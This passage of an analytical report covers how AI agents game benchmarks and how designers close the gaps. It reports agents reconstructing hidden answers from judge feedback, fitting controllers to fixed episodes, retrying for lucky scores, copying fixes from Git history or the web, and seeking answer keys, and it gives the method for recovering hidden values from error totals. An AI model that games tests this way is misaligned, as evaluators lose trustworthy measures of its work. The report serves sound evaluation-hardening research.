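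The safety of such a test depends on how many seeds an agent would have to try. At a million seeds per second, an agent could try 200,000 seeds in a fifth of a second and every 32-bit seed in 72 minutes, but trying every 64-bit seed would take about 585,000 years. Shao and colleagues recommend drawing seeds from a cryptographic source that the agent cannot enumerate. The generator also matters. Python's default generator is not cryptographic, and someone who sees 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs can reconstruct its internal state and predict the rest without knowing the seed.

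Agents also try this when nobody is testing for it. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, reports that a model it calls Sol twice searched unsuccessfully for private generator seeds so that it could reconstruct hidden answers.

### A speed test with repeated inputs

The third probe timed a routine for balancing the load in a mixture-of-experts model, a kind of neural network that sends each piece of text to a few specialized parts. Programs often run slowly at first, so the test ran the code three times as a warm-up before timing it on the same inputs. The agent's code saved its answers during the warm-up, so the test measured how long it took to look them up, about 0.009 milliseconds.

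The test was supposed to measure how fast the routine handles new work, which it can't do if the routine reuses saved results. Saving results is a standard programming technique, and it would be sensible if users kept asking for the same calculation. Using new inputs for the timed run or clearing the saved state beforehand would fix the test.

A sorting task in AutoLab has the same weakness, because it measures a program's speed in five runs on the same 50 million numbers. The agent in that audit wrote a real sorting program and did not exploit the repetition.

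### Scores that reveal hidden answers

EdgeBench gives agents at least 12 hours for each of its 134 tasks. An agent works in one isolated environment and submits its work to another, which runs the hidden tests and returns a score or a diagnosis. The agent can't access the hidden files, but it can still get information from the feedback. ByteDance found the following cases while developing and stress-testing the benchmark. It then revised or dropped the affected tasks, so these are not results for the finished version.

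One task was to write a program to control a simulated two-legged walker on an obstacle course. At first, the judge used the same episode every time. One agent's controller scored 301.5 on it, just above the 300 points that conventionally count as solving this course, but averaged only about 12 over 100 other episodes. The agent had fitted its controller to one course, much as the Brute memorized Atari games. Unlike the Brute, the agent never had direct access to the official episode, but the scores it got back were enough to tune the controller.

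In the fluid dynamics task, the judge reported the size of the error on each case. An agent used these errors to solve for the hidden answers. For example, if a case has one hidden number and a guess of 0 is off by 3.7, the number must be 3.7 or −3.7, and a second guess shows which. The agent made more than 400 submissions, perhaps because each case contained many numbers, and built a lookup table that scored a perfect 1.000. The best submission using a physical model scored 0.165.

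ByteDance responded by reporting less detail or combining the errors, and by limiting the number and rate of submissions. Combining the errors does not by itself keep the answers hidden. Suppose a task hides 100 numbers and reports only the total squared error, to full precision. An agent can submit all zeros and then change one guess to 1. If the hidden number there is t, the total changes by 1 − 2t, so the agent can calculate t. Repeating this for each number reveals all 100 in 101 submissions. The limit on submissions is therefore the main protection, though coarse rounding also helps, as it did on Kaggle's leaderboards.

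### Keeping the luckiest run

Using a different random episode each time, the obvious fix for the walker, can let an agent raise its best score through luck. In an EdgeBench task based on NetHack, a dungeon game with a lot of chance in it, an agent removed a fixed random seed because more variable results would give it a better chance of one very high score. Over 311 submissions, its average score was 484 and its best was 1,501.

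When only the best attempt counts, an agent gains by being erratic. Suppose one program always scores 600, while another's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 200. The table shows the expected best score after different numbers of submissions. In the last row, each submission's score is the average of 100 independent games.

| Submissions | 1 | 10 | 100 | 311 |
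|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady program | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Erratic program, one game each | 500 | 808 | 1,002 | 1,078 |
| Erratic program, 100 games each | 500 | 531 | 550 | 558 |

If each submission plays only one game, the worse program wins easily after ten tries. Averaging over 100 games cuts the standard deviation from 200 to 20, and then even 311 tries don't close the gap.

Agents can tune their work to one episode if the seed is fixed, or retry until they get a lucky one if it varies. EdgeBench now uses hidden sets of seeds to score tasks that have random outcomes. This mostly solves both problems, but an agent that submits often enough can still use its scores to tune its work to the hidden set. I expect it would be safest to run a final evaluation on fresh seeds after the agent has chosen what to submit.

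The same effect could inflate EdgeBench's main result, a smooth curve of performance against working time. The curve plots the best score so far, which never falls and would rise on a noisy task even if the agent learned nothing. Luck is unlikely to be the main explanation, because continuous runs did better than independent restarts. If the gains came only from repeated attempts, the restarts would have done just as well.

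### Learning from one attempt to the next

That comparison is also evidence that agents use what they learned earlier in a run. EdgeBench reports that longer context also improved retention. Agents can carry over a strategy in saved files or programs as well as in the conversation.

Shao and colleagues describe an example from Core War, a game in which small programs fight for control of a simulated memory. The task was to write one strong program. The test matched it against each opponent for 100 rounds in a row, and a small area of memory survived from round to round. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a program that alternated between two strategies, counted the wins of each, and then stuck with the better one. They count this as exploiting the test, since it relies on a fixed opponent and on memory that persists. That is debatable, because human players have long used this memory for the same purpose.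 If the benchmark was meant to reward programs that do well from the first round, its designers should have cleared the memory between rounds.

These results all concern repeated attempts at one task, so they do not show whether an agent would notice a regularity across *different* tasks in the same context. Some probably would, since language models have readily followed patterns in example questions. A researcher could test this by giving an agent a series of tasks in one conversation, with the solution always in the same kind of place, and comparing its results with those on a series where the place varies. Starting each task in a new conversation and a clean environment prevents such learning.

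### Fixes left in the repository

SWE-bench and its successors test whether an agent can fix real bugs in open-source software. The agent gets the project as it was before someone fixed the bug, and the benchmark runs tests on the agent's revised code. As the US standards agency NIST points out, newer versions of the project already contain the fix, so an agent can look it up. Sometimes the fix is already on the agent's machine, because Git, the tool programmers use to track changes, doesn't delete later versions of a project when someone goes back to an old one.

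*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) describes a task from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, in which the repository still contained the official fix. The agent listed every recorded change to the relevant file, found the one that fixed the bug and displayed its contents. Programmers routinely read a project's history, but when they work on a new bug, that history doesn't include the solution.

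The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, had language models review passing runs for evidence that the agent had deliberately used an improper route. The table shows the results for SWE-bench Pro. A task counts if any passing attempt contained a violation.

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
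| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Part of the final drop comes from counting only the tasks that each model passed. An agent that stops copying a fix may fail the task instead, and the task is then no longer counted. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, the cheating rate was 67% for Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1, so the counting method accounts for only about 7 percentage points of the drop.

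The drop in copying among the newer models is harder to explain. Most of it was in fixes copied from the Git history, and the researchers had not made sure that every model had the same access to that history or to the web, so they do not credit better alignment. Unequal access may also have affected the earlier rise, though an increase from 2% to 68% probably reflects more capable searching as well.

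Removing the later versions from the repository closes one route to the fix, but the web may be a larger one. Luo and colleagues cite an audit by the software company Cursor in which Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the published fix in 57% of 731 runs and searched the Git history in 9%. Shao and colleagues found a SWE-bench Pro task whose identifier contained the code identifying a public version of the project. The agent downloaded the project, searched its history for the fix and copied the files.

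A repair can also look complete when it isn't. On another task, Luo and colleagues blocked the Git route, replayed the agent's original commands and confirmed that they no longer worked. But a readable copy of a withheld test remained elsewhere on the machine, and one of seven new attempts read it. They conclude that designers should test a repair with new runs as well as by replaying the old one. New runs also show whether the task is still solvable. After the researchers cut off web access in a task about describing a robot arm, three models made three attempts each, and only one of the nine succeeded. This evidence comes from three repaired tasks, but the advice takes little effort to follow.

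OWE-Bench shows how a designer can limit the credit earned by a shortcut that can't be removed. One of its tasks asks for a program that turns unfamiliar technical drawings into 3D models, and it comes with public examples. Agents submitted copies of those examples in ten trials, six of which earned some credit. The benchmark sets its zero point at the score such a copy would get, which amounts to subtracting a partial-input baseline from every score. This left three of the six trials with nothing and the others with 3 to 21 points, which the researchers then also set to zero.

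### How often agents use exposures

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks, using a language model to check each run for exposures that affected the score. The share of runs in which the model found one ranged from 0% to 67% across benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Runs | With a finding | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 67.0% | Passing runs only |
| AutoLab | 36 | 66.7% | One per task |
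| SWE-bench Verified | 106 | 21.7% | Preselected as suspicious |
| SWE-bench Pro | 130 | 10.8% | Preselected as suspicious |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 85 | 9.4% | Preselected as suspicious |
| Terminal-Bench | 52 | 7.7% | Preselected as suspicious |
| WildClawBench | 105 | 5.7% | Preselected as suspicious |
| FrontierSWE, nl2repo, DeepSWE, Hy-BrowseComp Pro | 557 | 1.0–9.5% | Not preselected |
| MLS-Bench Lite and four internal test sets | 820 | 0% | Not preselected |

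The two highest figures, for Frontier Science and AutoLab, measure different things. On Frontier Science, agents mostly found the paper behind a research problem and copied its solution. The audit covered only the 494 of 960 runs that passed, so about a third of all attempts passed with the help of an exposure. The AutoLab figure counts tasks that contained an exposure, even if the agent ignored it, as with the joined tables above. It is not a rate of cheating, although the paper's abstract describes it as evidence of "exposures and reward hacking". On the other benchmarks, 76 of 1,855 runs (4%) had a finding, including the preselected ones.

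On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, the detector caught 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions, so the true rate on that benchmark is probably somewhat higher. Generator cases accounted for only 7 of 352 misleading scores in the audits with complete coverage, but the detector may miss more of them, because a program that assumes a convenient order of variables looks like any other program, whereas copying a published solution leaves a record of the search.

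The same model can exploit flaws far more often on one benchmark than on another. Luo and colleagues cite an evaluation by the research group METR in which OpenAI's o3 exploited flaws in 30.4% of its runs on one benchmark and 0.7% on another. Agents could see the scoring function in the first, which may explain the difference. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) found that simple shortcuts could earn near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks. An audit of past runs shows which of these shortcuts agents have used so far, but a more capable agent may find others.

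### Whether the newest models cheat less

In December 2026, news reports said that the latest agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than their rivals. The reports drew on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety tests of AI models. Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and averaged how often each one cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the two companies' models had the seven lowest rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of its runs.

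The data support the comparison between companies but not a general claim about new models. Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released within about a week of GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated in 18.6% and 8.0% of runs. The test also defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using, which is a serious fault but has little to do with finding a seed or a pattern in the data. An average can also hide a concentrated problem, since a model that cheated a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%.

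Task difficulty may affect cheating more than any of this. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can find an honest solution. This fits Claude Opus 4.6's behavior on BrowseComp, where it looked for the answer key after hundreds of ordinary searches had failed. A low cheating rate on tasks a model can solve is therefore weak evidence that it won't cheat on tasks it can't solve.

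Thaman also found that simple changes to the environment reduced the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 88%, without lowering the success rate. These figures imply that the exploit rate fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%.
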